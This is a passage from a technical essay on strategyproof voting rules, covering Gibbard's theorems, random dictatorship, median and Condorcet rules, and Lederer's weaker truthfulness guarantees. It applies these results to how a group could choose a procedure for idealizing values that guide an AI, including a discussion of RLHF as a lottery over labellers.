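An obvious way around the second premise is to ask people how strongly they care. *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2007) illustrates the appeal with a thousand voters who each have a different favourite but share the same second choice. Random dictatorship can never select that second choice. Unlike rankings, numerical ratings could reveal how good a compromise it is.

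If a strategyproof rule doesn't use chance, it has to ignore any numerical ratings people give the options, so there is no point in asking for them. *Ordinality in Random Allocation* (2025), a paper on dividing goods among people, makes this point and adds that the case is less straightforward when the rule produces lotteries.

In *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978), Gibbard answered the question for a very wide class of ballots. Each voter chooses from a finite list of strategies, and each combination of strategies leads to a lottery over finitely many options. A strategy could be a grade from 0 to 10 for each procedure, which gives 1,331 possible ballots for three procedures. It could also be a list of the procedures the voter approves of, or a complete plan for voting in several rounds. Honesty has no clear meaning for some of these ballots, so Gibbard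 instead requires that every voter, whatever her utilities, have a strategy that serves her at least as well as any other, regardless of what the other voters do. He calls such a system straightforward.

He proves that every straightforward system is again a mixture of unilateral and duple ones, if we consider only a set of strategies that includes a best one for each utility scale. The theorem doesn't assume efficiency. If the system must also adopt a unanimous favourite for certain, the earlier argument for random dictatorship applies, with strategies in place of rankings. A straightforward system that meets this condition is therefore a lottery over people, even if it uses grades, approvals or extra rounds of voting.

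The 1978 theorem doesn't cover a ballot on which a voter may write any number she likes, because it applies only when each voter has finitely many strategies. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013) stress in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* that Gibbard's proof depends on this restriction. It matters little in practice, since a form with room for three decimal places has only finitely many possible entries. The theoretical problem is harder because Gibbard's 1977 proof relies throughout on the fact that strategyproof schemes for rankings are localized. When voters report utilities, as Dutta and colleagues explain, changing the number for one option could in principle alter the probabilities of all the others.

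In the unpublished paper *Strategy Proofness of Voting Procedures with Lotteries as Outcomes and Infinite Sets of Strategies*, Hylland (1980) showed that random dictatorship is still the only possibility in the harder case where voters report exact utilities. Dutta and colleagues set out to give a simpler proof. They assume unanimity, at least three options, and a single favourite for each voter, though voters may be indifferent between options below their favourite.

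The first step of the proof relies on unanimity. Suppose Ann and Bob are the only voters. Ann's favourite is A. Bob values B at 1, A at 0.99 and C at 0. If Bob pretended that A was his favourite, unanimity would guarantee A, which is worth 0.99 to him. His honest report must do at least as well, so it can't give C a probability above 0.01. As A's value to Bob approaches 1, C's probability approaches 0, leaving A and B to share all the probability. The remaining steps are meant to show that this split always follows the same two weights, one for each voter, and that only favourites ever get any probability. An argument that treats two voters as one then extends the result to larger groups.

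One of these steps was wrong. In an erratum with the same title, Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) credit John Hegeman of Stanford University with noticing that they had interchanged two limits without justification. The step was supposed to show that A's share is the same whether Ann or Bob is the voter who is nearly indifferent between A and B. They could prove an inequality in one direction but not in the other, unless they added an assumption. They suggest three that would do:

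- Voters may have several favourites, and the scheme's probabilities change continuously with the reports.
- If all voters have the same two top options, every other option gets probability zero.
- If all voters have the same bottom option, that option gets probability zero.

They could not say whether any such addition is really necessary for their proof.

The mistake doesn't weaken the argument about idealization procedures, because the argument's third premise already implies one of these assumptions. If everyone has the same top two procedures, everyone prefers each of them to every other procedure, so ex post efficiency gives the others probability zero. The repaired proof is therefore enough for a group that accepts the third premise.

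A group that insists only on unanimity can rely on Nandeibam's *The structure of decision schemes with cardinal preferences* (2013), which assumes strategyproofness and unanimity and allows ties. Nandeibam first shows that every coalition of voters has a fixed amount of power and that the power of separate coalitions adds up. According to Dutta and colleagues, Hylland and an earlier version of Nandeibam's paper conclude that when voters may have several equal favourites, each voter controls a fixed share of the probability, which goes to one or more of her favourites. Not every scheme of this kind is strategyproof, because strategyproofness also depends on how the scheme divides a voter's share among her favourites.

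All these results assume that a voter's second choice may be almost as good as their first. Dutta and colleagues also consider the case where a voter who values two options differently must value them at least some amount g apart, on a scale from 0 to 1. For two voters and three options, they construct a strategyproof and unanimous scheme that can select a compromise, but only if both voters value it at 0.5 or more, and then with a probability of at most g/(1 + g). If g is 0.1, that maximum is about 9%, and the designers would have to know that g was at least 0.1.

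### What numbers can achieve without unanimity

Richer ballots do help a group that gives up unanimity. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen rescale each voter's utilities so that her best option is worth 1 and her worst 0, then add up the utilities for each option. They score a scheme by its expected total as a share of the best option's total, in the worst case over all possible utilities. With three options and many voters, random ballot guarantees only about half of the best total. The best strategyproof scheme that uses only rankings guarantees somewhere between 0.616 and 0.641 of it, and a scheme that also uses numbers guarantees more than 0.660.

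That scheme draws one voter and sometimes adopts her favourite, but at other times it uses a "quadratic lottery" devised by Feige and Tennenholtz. A lottery of this type rewards a voter for saying truthfully how much she likes her middle option. Suppose she reports that it is worth a. Her first choice then gets a probability of (4 − a²)/6, her second (1 + 2a)/6 and her last (1 − a)²/6. If the middle option is really worth b to her, her expected utility is

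(4 − a²)/6 + b × (1 + 2a)/6 = (4 + b + b² − (a − b)²)/6,

which is highest when a equals b. So honesty is her best policy, and the scheme learns something that no ranking could reveal. The price is that it sometimes picks an option that the drawn voter likes less than her favourite, even when all the other voters share her ranking. This violates the third premise, and it buys only a modest improvement over the best schemes that use rankings.

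We don't know exactly what else is possible. In *Strategy-proof probabilistic rules for expected utility maximizers* (1998), van der Stel, Bogomolnaia and Barberà described a large class of strategyproof schemes for voters who compare lotteries by expected utility. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen wrote in 2013 that a complete description of such schemes was still an open problem. Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) prove that incentive-compatible voting rules that satisfy a continuity condition can use only rankings. The condition must be more demanding than it sounds, because the quadratic lottery uses more than rankings and its probabilities change smoothly with the reported number. The open problem makes no difference to a group that accepts the third premise, though, because any scheme in the full class that isn't a random dictatorship will fail ex post efficiency.

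People who rank procedures differ in their forecasts as well as their values, so the designers might ask for both. *Strategy-proof Choice of Acts* examines rules under which voters report how likely they think various states of the world are and how much they value each outcome. The group then adopts a plan that fixes an outcome for every state. If the rule is strategyproof and its outcomes are efficient in every state, the plan must give some voter her favourite outcome in each state, though the voter may differ between states. The state of the world can therefore serve as the random draw, but the plan never includes a compromise that is nobody's favourite.

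### How much random dictatorship a nearly efficient scheme contains

Suppose the group relaxes the third premise a little and tolerates a small chance of using a procedure that everyone likes less than another. Brandt and colleagues measure how close the resulting scheme is to a lottery over people. They split a strategyproof scheme into a random dictatorship and some other strategyproof scheme, making the random dictatorship's share as large as possible. This largest share is 1 for random ballot and 0 for a majority vote on a random pair.

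The other part must also be strategyproof. Otherwise the measure would give Ann a share even in rules that ignore everyone's reports. For example, choosing one of three procedures at random with equal probability is the same as adopting Ann's favourite with probability 1/3 and otherwise tossing a coin between the other two. Used alone, that coin toss would reward Ann for lying about her favourite, so it can't serve as the other part. The random choice therefore correctly gets a share of 0.

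We can find the share without splitting up the scheme. For each voter, we find the smallest increase in her second choice's probability when she moves it to the top of her ballot, across all the ballots the others could cast. The share is the sum of these increases.

One scheme gives a procedure one point each time a voter ranks it above another, and makes its probability proportional to its points. Among the nine voters, A has 11 points, B has 12 and C has 4, so their probabilities are 11/27, 12/27 and 4/27. A procedure gains exactly one point when a voter moves it from second to first. Each voter therefore contributes 1/27 to random ballot's share of the scheme, which comes to 9/27, or one third. The other two thirds of the time, the scheme draws a voter at random and picks at random between her top two procedures.

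That remainder also depends on only one voter, so one might prefer to measure how often a single person's ballot decides the outcome, but this measure can have several values for the same scheme. The points scheme is equivalent to drawing one voter and one pair of procedures and adopting whichever of the pair she prefers. We can describe it as a mixture of schemes that each depend on one voter, if we imagine drawing the voter first, or as a mixture of schemes that each choose between two procedures, if we imagine drawing the pair first. The measure used by Brandt and colleagues gives one third in either case.

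Their bound, mentioned earlier, rests on what happens when the share is 0. They prove that such a scheme must, for some combination of ballots, give a probability of at least 1/m to an option that everyone likes less than another. This is no better than choosing blindly among the m options. If a scheme contains random dictatorship with a share of t, the rest of it has this defect, and so the whole scheme gives some such option at least (1 − t)/m. The smallest share of random dictatorship that a group must accept is therefore:

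| Highest chance allowed for any one unanimously worse procedure | 3 procedures | 10 procedures | 50 procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 99% | 95% |

The bound gets looser as the number of procedures grows, but for a long list, a low tolerance per procedure doesn't mean that the scheme is nearly efficient in any sense the voters would care about. The tolerance applies to each procedure separately. With 50 procedures and a tolerance of 1%, the group could use random ballot half the time and pick a procedure uniformly at random the other half. If all voters had the same favourite, each of the other 49 procedures would win with probability 1%, and together they would win 49% of the time.

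The tolerance doesn't make any attractive new schemes possible either. Brandt and colleagues show that with four or more options, any scheme that meets the bound exactly and treats all voters and all options alike is a mixture of random ballot and picking an option at random without regard to the ballots.

The group might instead hope to favour an option that would beat every other in a majority vote, as B would among the nine voters. With m options, where m is at least four, and at least five voters, a strategyproof scheme that guarantees such an option a probability of p must sometimes give a probability of at least p × (m − 2)/(m − 1) to an option that everyone likes less than another. With ten procedures, for instance, a scheme that guarantees a majority winner a 20% chance must sometimes give a chance of nearly 18% or more to a procedure that everyone likes less than one particular alternative.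 Among schemes that treat all voters equally and all options equally, those that do best on this trade-off mix random ballot with a majority vote on a random pair of options, as Gibbard's coin flip between the two does.

### What it costs to keep majority votes on pairs

A group that dislikes lotteries over people could drop the third premise altogether and rely on majority votes on random pairs. Each voter then counts equally in every vote. Suppose, however, that all voters have the same favourite among m procedures. It wins whenever it is in the pair and can't win otherwise. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and m − 1 of them contain the favourite, so its chance is

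(m − 1) ÷ (m(m − 1)/2) = 2/m.

The chance that a unanimous favourite wins therefore depends on the scheme and on the length of the list:

| Number of procedures | Random ballot | Coin flip between the two | Majority vote on a random pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 83% | 67% |
| 5 | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| 10 | 100% | 60% | 20% |
| 20 | 100% | 55% | 10% |

Drawing some pairs more often than others doesn't solve the problem. Each draw includes two procedures, so the procedures' chances of being drawn always add up to 2. At least one of the m procedures must therefore have a chance of 2/m or less, and that one might be everybody's favourite. The designers could make promising procedures more likely to be drawn, but they would be using their own judgement of what is promising.

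The worst case for total utility is also bad. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen find that as the number of options m grows, random ballot guarantees a fraction of the best possible total that shrinks in proportion to 1/m, while for majority votes on random pairs the fraction shrinks in proportion to 1/m². Picking an option at random without looking at the reports also guarantees a fraction proportional to 1/m, which is better than the guarantee for majority votes on random pairs.

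A list of idealization procedures could easily become long. Full information might or might not include vivid experience of other people's lives, and group deliberation might last for ten years or ten thousand. Each version is a separate option if people rank it separately. With 20 versions on the list, there is a 90% chance that a vote on a random pair would leave out a procedure that everyone ranked first.

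The group could avoid this by cutting the list to two before the vote, since majority voting works well with only two options. But if the designers choose the two, they regain much of the power the vote was meant to take from them, and they may leave out a procedure that everyone prefers to both. If the voters choose the two, their nominations become part of the voting system, and Gibbard's 1978 theorem applies to the nominations and the final vote together.

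## The view that preferences over procedures have enough structure to escape

Gibbard's theorem concerns rules that must work for every combination of rankings. A critic can reply that real voters will never produce most of those combinations. If the designers know that certain rankings of procedures won't occur, they can use a rule that rewards lying only when those rankings occur. How much this helps depends on what kind of structure people's preferences have.

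### Ordering procedures by how far they depart from present values

Light correction (C) probably changes people's values least, full information (A) most, and group deliberation (B) somewhere in between. Suppose each voter has a favourite procedure and, on either side of it in this order, likes procedures less the further they are from it. These preferences are called single-peaked. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, trace the idea to work by Duncan Black in 1948. With three procedures, the condition excludes the two rankings that put B last. Chatterji, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Fixed Ballot Rules and Hybrid Domains*, give the number of single-peaked rankings of m options as 2^(m − 1), so with ten procedures the condition excludes all but 512 of the 3,628,800 rankings.

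None of the nine voters ranks B last, so the group can use the median rule. It lines up the nine first choices in the agreed order,

C, C, B, B, **B**, A, A, A, A,

and adopts the one in the middle. B wins for certain, whereas random ballot gives it a probability of only 1/3.

*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) has a short proof that nobody can gain by lying under this rule when the number of voters is odd. For the nine voters it goes like this:

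1. The three B-first voters already have their favourite.
2. An A-first voter would like the middle of the line to move towards A, but her ballot is already on that side. If she reports B or C instead, the fifth ballot is still B.
3. A C-first voter is on the other side. If she reports B, nothing changes. If she reports A, the line has one C, three Bs and five As, so A wins, which is her last choice.

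A voter can move the median only by reporting a favourite on the opposite side of it from her true one, and this moves the median further from her true favourite. Because her preferences are single-peaked, she likes any result in that direction less than the original median.

That last step fails for a voter whose preferences aren't single-peaked. Suppose four voters put A first, one puts B first and four put C first, so B is the median. An A-first voter who ranks C second and B last can report C. C then has five of the nine ballots and becomes the median, so she gets her second choice instead of her last.

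The median is always somebody's first choice, so people can never all prefer another procedure to it. The rule is therefore ex post efficient as well as strategyproof, and it doesn't use chance.

Other rules also have these properties. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) restates a 1980 theorem by Hervé Moulin. If preferences are single-peaked, a rule that doesn't use chance is efficient, strategyproof and equally responsive to all voters exactly when it is a generalized median rule. Such a rule adds n − 1 fixed ballots to the n real ones and takes the median of all the ballots. With nine voters, there are eight fixed ballots. If four are for C and four for A, they cancel out and leave the ordinary median. If six are for C and two for A, the group adopts A only when at least seven voters put it first, and adopts C whenever at least three voters put it first. A cautious group could therefore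 require a large majority for a large departure from present values without giving anyone a reason to lie.

But somebody has to choose the fixed ballots and the order of the procedures. The designers must settle the order before they see the votes, because otherwise a voter could change it with a false ballot.

### Profiles in which one procedure beats every other

B would also beat either rival in a majority vote, so it is the Condorcet winner. With an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, the median first choice is always the Condorcet winner. But a group can have a Condorcet winner without agreeing on any order of the procedures. The Condorcet rule selects the Condorcet winner and applies only when there is one.

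Suppose B is the Condorcet winner when everyone is honest, and one voter's false ballot makes A the Condorcet winner instead. The majority between A and B has reversed and only her ballot has changed, so she must have moved A above B. She therefore truly prefers B to A, and the lie has hurt her. The same argument works for a group of voters who lie together, since at least one of them must have moved A above B.

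Random ballot doesn't protect in this way against groups that agree to vote dishonestly. Suppose each of the nine voters values her first choice at 1, her second at 0.9 and her last at 0. If everyone votes honestly, an A-first voter expects 4/9 + 3/9 × 0.9, or about 0.74. If all nine agree to put B first, B wins for certain, which is worth 0.9 to an A-first voter. The other voters gain too.

Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, find all the strategyproof schemes for groups that always have a Condorcet winner. They require only that a scheme be non-imposing, meaning that for each option there is some combination of ballots that makes it win for certain. With at least three options and an odd number of voters, such a scheme must be a mixture of dictatorships and the Condorcet rule. The nine voters could toss a coin between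 the Condorcet rule and random ballot, for example, which would give B a probability of 2/3, A 2/9 and C 1/9. They could also leave out the random ballot altogether. (With an even number of voters, a single voter can't replace one Condorcet winner with another. The same result then holds if the group adds a fixed ballot to break majority ties and allows every profile that has a Condorcet winner after this.)

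The guarantee covers only false ballots that leave the group with a Condorcet winner. Suppose two of the four A-first voters actually rank C second:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 2 | A | C | B |
| 3 | B | A | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |

B beats both A and C by 5 to 4. If one of the voters in the top row now pretends to prefer C to B, C beats B by 5 to 4, B still beats A by 5 to 4, and A still beats C by 7 to 2. There is then no Condorcet winner, so the group needs a fallback rule. If the fallback is plurality voting, A wins with four first choices, and the voter who lied prefers A to B.

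A cleverer fallback won't help. Brandt and colleagues prove that if the scheme must also handle even one profile without a Condorcet winner, only random dictatorships are strategyproof and non-imposing, as long as the enlarged set of profiles is connected. A set is connected if we can get from any profile in it to any other by repeatedly swapping two adjacent options on one ballot, without leaving the set. If each ballot has the same options above some option x in both profiles, we must also be able to get from one to the other without swapping x.

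The proof starts from the fact that the scheme is a mixture of dictatorships and the Condorcet rule whenever there is a Condorcet winner. In a profile that has none, every option x loses to some other option y by a majority. If everyone in that majority moves y to the top of her ballot, the options above x on each ballot stay the same, so x keeps its probability. But y is now the Condorcet winner, so x can get probability only from the dictatorships of voters who put x first. This is true of every option in the original profile, and the probabilities there must add up to 1, so the dictatorships must have all the weight and the Condorcet rule none.

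Connectedness excludes some cases. If an extra profile differs from every profile with a Condorcet winner in at least two voters' ballots, no single voter can create it by lying, and the scheme can produce any result there. But in practice, a group that can't rule out cycles also can't rule out those that a single voter could cause.

Elkind et al. and Brandt et al. both cite evidence that real elections usually have a Condorcet winner. This evidence is encouraging, but those voters were choosing among candidates and parties they knew something about. Nobody has comparable evidence about preferences over procedures that have never been run.

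### Decisions that add up

Preferences may also have structure because an AI makes many separate decisions and people care about the total effect. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that repeatedly chooses between two options, each described by its features. If the options are patients who need a kidney, the features might include how long each has waited and how many years of life each would gain. Each person has a linear utility function, which means that she gives every feature a weight, and an option's utility to her is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight.

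To find a model's impact, they subtract ½ from the model's probability of choosing the first option in each decision, then multiply the result by the first option's features minus the second's. The impact is the average of these products over all the decisions the model will face, so it has one number for each feature. Multiplying each number by a person's weight for that feature and adding the results gives her welfare relative to a model that decides everything by tossing a coin. Two models with the same impact are therefore equally good for everyone, even if they have quite different parameters.

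Suppose an AI faces two kinds of decision equally often. In decision 1 the options differ by 2 units of one feature, and in decision 2 they differ by 2 units of another. If the AI chooses the first option with probability p in decision 1 and q in decision 2, its impact is (p − ½, q − ½), so the possible impacts fill a square. The paper's main theorem is that the possible impacts always form a symmetric convex shape with flat sides, and that any impact inside the shape comes from exactly one setting of the parameters, ignoring changes that make no difference to any decision. The model with the highest total welfare is then the one whose impact is at the corner furthest in the direction of the summed weights.

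Let Ann's weights on the two features be 3 and 1, Bob's −1 and 2, and Cleo's −1 and −1. Three ways of choosing a model give these results:

| Method | p | q | Ann | Bob | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total welfare | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Majority vote on each decision | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Random dictatorship | 1/3 | 2/3 | −0.33 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 |

Maximizing total welfare rewards exaggeration. If Cleo claims that her weights are −10 and −10, the summed weights become −8 and −7, so the AI always picks the second option. Her welfare rises from −1 to 1.

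She can't do this under majority voting, because only the direction of her preference counts. Her vote on one decision doesn't affect the other, and her welfare is the sum of what she gets from each, so she should vote honestly on both. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the same holds for any rule that settles each decision by a separate vote, provided that an extra vote for an option never lowers its probability and a unanimous vote is decisive. They call such rules voting by issues.

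Random dictatorship is the special case in which an option's probability equals its share of the vote. The group can draw one person for all the decisions or a new person for each. It can also build a single model that chooses the first option with probability 1/3 in decision 1 and 2/3 in decision 2. This model gives everyone the same expected welfare as the lottery, without anyone having to draw a dictator. Such a model exists whenever the lottery's average impact lies inside the shape. If it lies on the edge, a single model can come as close as we like but can't match it exactly.

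The theorem doesn't force random dictatorship here because linear utility rules out most rankings of models. Of the 24 ways to rank the example's four models that never use chance, only eight are possible, since anyone who likes one model best must like its exact opposite least. There are other kinds of strategyproof rule in this setting besides voting by issues, and nobody has an explicit description of all the strategyproof rules.

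The paper also finds that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots, is close to a lottery over people. In its usual form, the method pools many people's comparisons of pairs of answers and ignores who made them. If the model faces the same mix of queries as in training, its expected impact is the same as if it answered each one by copying a randomly drawn labeller. If, in addition, labellers always choose the answer they prefer and each provides the same share of the labels on every query, the result is a random dictatorship. If labellers instead choose more consistently when they care more, a labeller can always gain by exaggerating how much she cares.

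Random dictatorship can fall far short of the highest possible total. In the table it achieves only a ninth of that total, because Ann cares a lot about decision 1 and the other two mildly disagree with her. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this fraction can be as close to zero as we like. To see how large the shortfall is in practice, they estimated people's weights from choices in four datasets. The majority margin in their results is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a decision, so it is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if they split evenly.

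| Dataset | Options | Welfare lost under random dictatorship | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney Allocation | Patients | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Community Alignment | Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| 412 Food Rescue | Recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Moral Machine | Groups of characters in trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

These figures measure the loss from random dictatorship, but a group that wants honest votes might lose less under another rule. The comparison leaves out majority voting on each decision, which is also strategyproof and does three times as well in the example with Ann, Bob and Cleo.

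The Moral Machine figure is the least reliable. In a test on 200 participants, the linear model correctly predicted only 60.1% of held-out choices, compared with 87.8% for kidneys, and its probability estimates were less accurate than assigning 50% to every choice. Badly estimated weights probably make people look more divided than they are, so the true loss is probably smaller.

The researchers also tried adding squared features. This clearly improved the predictions only for kidneys, and even there, acting on the simpler model would have reduced welfare by just 1.1%. The largest reduction in any dataset was 4.0%.

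To use voting by issues on idealization procedures, the nine voters would have to split the procedures into parts. They might vote separately on whether to give people full information and whether to have them deliberate. A includes only information, B includes only deliberation, and C includes neither, but the split also creates a fourth procedure that includes both. If the values of the parts add up, anyone who prefers both A and B to C must like each part, and so must like the combination best. Seven of the nine voters have these preferences, and the combination would win 7 to 2 on each vote.

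Some of the seven might be horrified, since one may have ranked A first because she thinks fully informed people don't need to deliberate, and another because she fears what they would talk each other into. When the parts affect each other's value like this, the votes are no longer strategyproof. Suppose a voter trusts full information only if people can talk it over. Compared with C, she values information alone at −1, deliberation alone at 1 and the two together at 3. She should vote for information if deliberation will pass and against it otherwise, so her best vote depends on how the others vote.

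Wojtowicz and colleagues can handle more complicated preferences by adding features, but they still assume that welfare adds up across decisions. That assumption is reasonable for kidneys, since giving a kidney to one patient today hardly changes which patient should get one next month. It is much less plausible for the parts of an idealization procedure, which all act on the same minds.

It is more plausible for the decisions an AI makes after the idealization. The group could draw a new voter for each decision and use her favourite procedure, so that A would settle 4/9 of the decisions on average, B 3/9 and C 2/9. This is still a lottery over people, but with many small draws instead of one large one. It suits only decisions that don't need to fit together.

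### Letting each person choose for herself

The group might let each person pick the procedure for idealizing her own values. But CEV combines the results into one decision, so people could still gain by choosing tactically.

Suppose the AI idealizes the values of Ann, Bob and Cleo, places each result on a scale from 0 to 100, and acts on the average. Ann trusts light correction, which she expects to put her at 60, and she wants the AI to act on a value as close to 60 as possible. She expects Bob and Cleo to end up at 30 each. If she asks for light correction, the average is 40. If she asks for full information, which she doesn't trust but expects to put her at 90, the average is 50. So she asks for full information, even though she thinks it will distort her values, because it brings the average closer to 60.

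The AI could remove this incentive by using the median instead of the average. The median is 30 whichever procedure Ann chooses. Whatever results she expects for the others, she can't do better than to ask for the procedure she trusts, for the same reason that nobody gains by lying under the median rule. But this works only if the AI can reduce everyone's values to points on a line and each person wants an outcome close to her own point. Choosing a procedure for oneself is a kind of ballot, so without some such structure, Gibbard's 1978 theorem applies to the whole system.

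Group deliberation also doesn't fit this scheme well, because a person can't do it alone. If three people choose it, the AI has to decide whether they deliberate only with each other or also with people who chose something else. Either way, someone might choose deliberation mainly to change the others' minds.

### Whether shared forecasts would restore the structure

The main objection to relying on single-peaked preferences is that people with different forecasts can rank the procedures in any order, as the argument for a lottery showed. With only three procedures, this is true even if people agree about where two of them lead.

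With a longer list, partial agreement preserves some of the structure. Suppose the group adds a procedure O, which leaves values exactly as they are, and a procedure D, which raises everyone's intelligence before idealizing. Everyone agrees that O departs least, then C, and that D departs most, but they disagree about the order of A and B. Chatterji and colleagues describe the schemes for such cases that are strategyproof and always adopt a unanimous favourite. Each voter has a fixed weight, and A and B each win with a probability equal to the total weight of the voters who put it first, as under random dictatorship. The scheme has freedom only at the end of the list where people agree on the order of several procedures, which here are O and C. Together, O and C must receive the total weight of the voters who put either one first, but the scheme may divide that weight between them differently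 from random dictatorship.

Defenders of the structural view can reply that voters could bring their forecasts closer together by studying the same trial runs or simulations before they vote. If everyone expects C, B and A to land in that order along the line they care about, nobody ranks B last, because it is always between the other two, even if people disagree about the distances. In the earlier examples where all six rankings survived, A could land on either side of B.

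Even shared forecasts would be uncertain, and that uncertainty can disrupt the order. Suppose everyone agrees that C will land at 40 and A at 60, and that B is equally likely to land at 20 or 80. B's average is 50, between the other two, but a voter whose ideal point is 50 ranks B last because it is certain to miss by 30, while A and C each miss by 10.

Even so, an odd number of voters will have a Condorcet winner if each voter's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and her ideal point t. Her expected loss from a procedure is then

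(average outcome − t)² + variance.

When we subtract one procedure's expected loss from another's, t² cancels and the difference is linear in t. So if we order the voters by their ideal points, their preference between any two procedures switches at most once along the line. If the middle voter prefers one procedure to another, so does everyone on at least one side of her, and she and they form a majority. Her favourite therefore beats every other procedure. The group can safely use the Condorcet rule, provided the ballot allows only rankings that fit the shared forecasts.

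All of this assumes that people care about a single dimension. Suppose they care both about how much human values change and about whether religious traditions survive. Each procedure then leads to a point on a plane. Unless the three points lie on a straight line, voters with different ideal points can hold all six rankings, even if they agree exactly on where every procedure leads. Elkind and colleagues note that preferences based on distance can produce majority cycles in two or more dimensions. Better forecasts can't solve this problem, because the voters disagree about what they want. To rely on a single dimension, the designers would have to know before the vote that people's values differ along roughly one line, which is unlikely while they are still deciding how to find out what people value.

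## The view that a weaker guarantee of truthfulness is enough

Even if the designers accept that voters may rank the procedures in any order, they can settle for a weaker guarantee of truthfulness than the argument for a lottery requires. Many lies help a voter only on some utility scales, or only if the voter knows how everyone else will vote. A group that tolerates such lies might be able to leave less to chance than random ballot does.

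Random ballot leaves a lot to chance. If eight of the nine voters rank C last and the ninth ranks it first, C still wins one time in nine. Lederer notes that, by a 2002 result of Benoît's, every rule that is strategyproof in Gibbard's sense sometimes gives a chance of winning to an option that all but one voter rank last.

### Protecting voters who have a clear favourite

Lederer instead chooses a set of utility scales and requires only that voters with those scales can't gain by lying. He proposes two variants of random ballot that meet this weaker requirement for large sets of scales.

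- **RD^k** adopts a procedure for certain if all but at most k voters rank it first. Otherwise it draws a ballot at random.
- **OMNI\*** adopts a procedure for certain if more than half the voters rank it first. Otherwise it gives an equal chance to every procedure that at least one voter ranks first.

As before, let a voter's best procedure be worth 1 to her, her worst 0 and her middle one b. None of the three procedures has five first places among the nine voters, so OMNI\* gives each a probability of 1/3, and a B-first voter expects (1 + b)/3. If she puts A first instead, A has five first places and wins for certain, which is worth b to her. She gains by lying if b is more than ½. With three procedures, OMNI\* guarantees that voters who value their second choice at no more than ½ have no reason to lie. With more procedures, the guarantee covers voters whose second choice is worth no more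 to them than the average of all the procedures. If there are ten procedures, a voter who cares only about her top two is covered only if her second choice is worth at most 1/9.

Under RD^k, a voter cannot gain by lying if the gap between her first and second choices is at least k times the gap between her second and last. With three procedures, this requires b to be at most 1/(k + 1). In the worst case for RD^4, four voters put A first, four put C first, and Ann puts B first and A second. Her honest ballot has an expected value to her of 1/9 + 4b/9, while putting A first makes A win and gives her b. She gains by lying if b is more than 1/5.

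| Rule, for nine voters and three procedures | First places that guarantee a win | Highest b it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Random ballot | 9 | any |
| RD^1 | 8 | 1/2 |
| RD^2 | 7 | 1/3 |
| RD^4 | 5 | 1/5 |
| OMNI\* | 5 | 1/2 |

OMNI\* does well in this table because it ignores the size of a minority. C has a one in three chance although only two of the nine voters put it first. On a long list where every procedure has at least one supporter and none has a majority, OMNI\* gives every procedure the same chance.

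Lederer also shows that rules that look only at how many voters put each option in each place have little room for improvement. With three options, no such rule can protect voters whose b is above ½ if it guarantees a win to any option that all but one voter rank first. Other rules can do a little better. A computer search found one for four voters and three options that protects voters with b between 1/3 and 2/3, but it depends on several special cases, and Lederer sees little value in rules of this kind.

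### Adopting the majority winner

None of these rules would adopt B for certain, although B beats both A and C in majority votes. Lederer proves that with four or more options, no rule can both adopt the Condorcet winner whenever there is one and keep voters honest, even if the designers know exactly how much every voter values each place in her ranking. (The proof covers any number of voters from five up, except six and eight.)

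Suppose three voters have the rankings

x, y, …, z

y, z, …, x

z, x, …, y.

Majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, so there is no Condorcet winner. But each voter can create one by swapping her top two options, which makes her second choice win for certain. She has no reason to do this only if the rule's lottery is worth at least as much to her as her second choice. Each of x, y and z is one voter's best option, another's second and the third's worst, so the lottery's value, averaged over the three voters, is at most the average value of a best, a second and a worst option. All three voters can therefore be kept honest only if a second choice is worth no more than halfway between the best and the worst.

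In a similar example with five voters, the Condorcet winner is one voter's second-to-last option, and she can create a cycle by lying. Such voters will be honest only if they value their second-to-last option at or above the halfway point. With four or more options, this is impossible, because a voter values her second choice more than her second-to-last.

With three options, the second choice is also the second-to-last, so both conditions hold if its value is exactly halfway between those of the first and last choices. Lederer shows that the group can then select the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise choose uniformly at random among the three options. For the nine voters, this rule selects B with certainty. Potthoff suggested the rule in 1970, and Lederer proves that it is the only one that works in this case when the number of voters is odd.

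Few voters will have a b of exactly ½, but a voter has little to gain by lying if b is close to ½. A voter whose second choice is the Condorcet winner may be able to create a cycle and get (1 + b)/3 instead of b. If there is already a cycle, she may be able to make her second choice the Condorcet winner and get b instead of (1 + b)/3. The gain is at most |2b − 1|/3, which is less than 0.07 if b is 0.6 and 0.3 if b is 0.95.

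### When two procedures seem almost equally good

All of these rules tempt a voter who is nearly indifferent between her two best options. She gives up almost nothing by switching to her second choice, so she will switch if this makes her worst option much less likely. Lederer turns this into a general limit. Suppose ℓ of the n voters rank an option first, so that random ballot gives it a probability of ℓ/n. An ex post efficient rule can't guarantee it more than ℓ/n + ε if the rule must also protect voters for whom

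(first choice − second choice) ≤ ε/2 × (second choice − third choice).

With three procedures and an ε of 0.05, this covers voters whose b is about 0.976 or more. A rule that protects them can't guarantee more than a 65% chance of winning to a procedure that 60% of voters rank first, however many voters there are. Lederer has a sharper result for small groups. With nine voters and three procedures, an ex post efficient rule that protects voters with a b of 7/8 can't guarantee a win even to a procedure that eight of the nine rank first.

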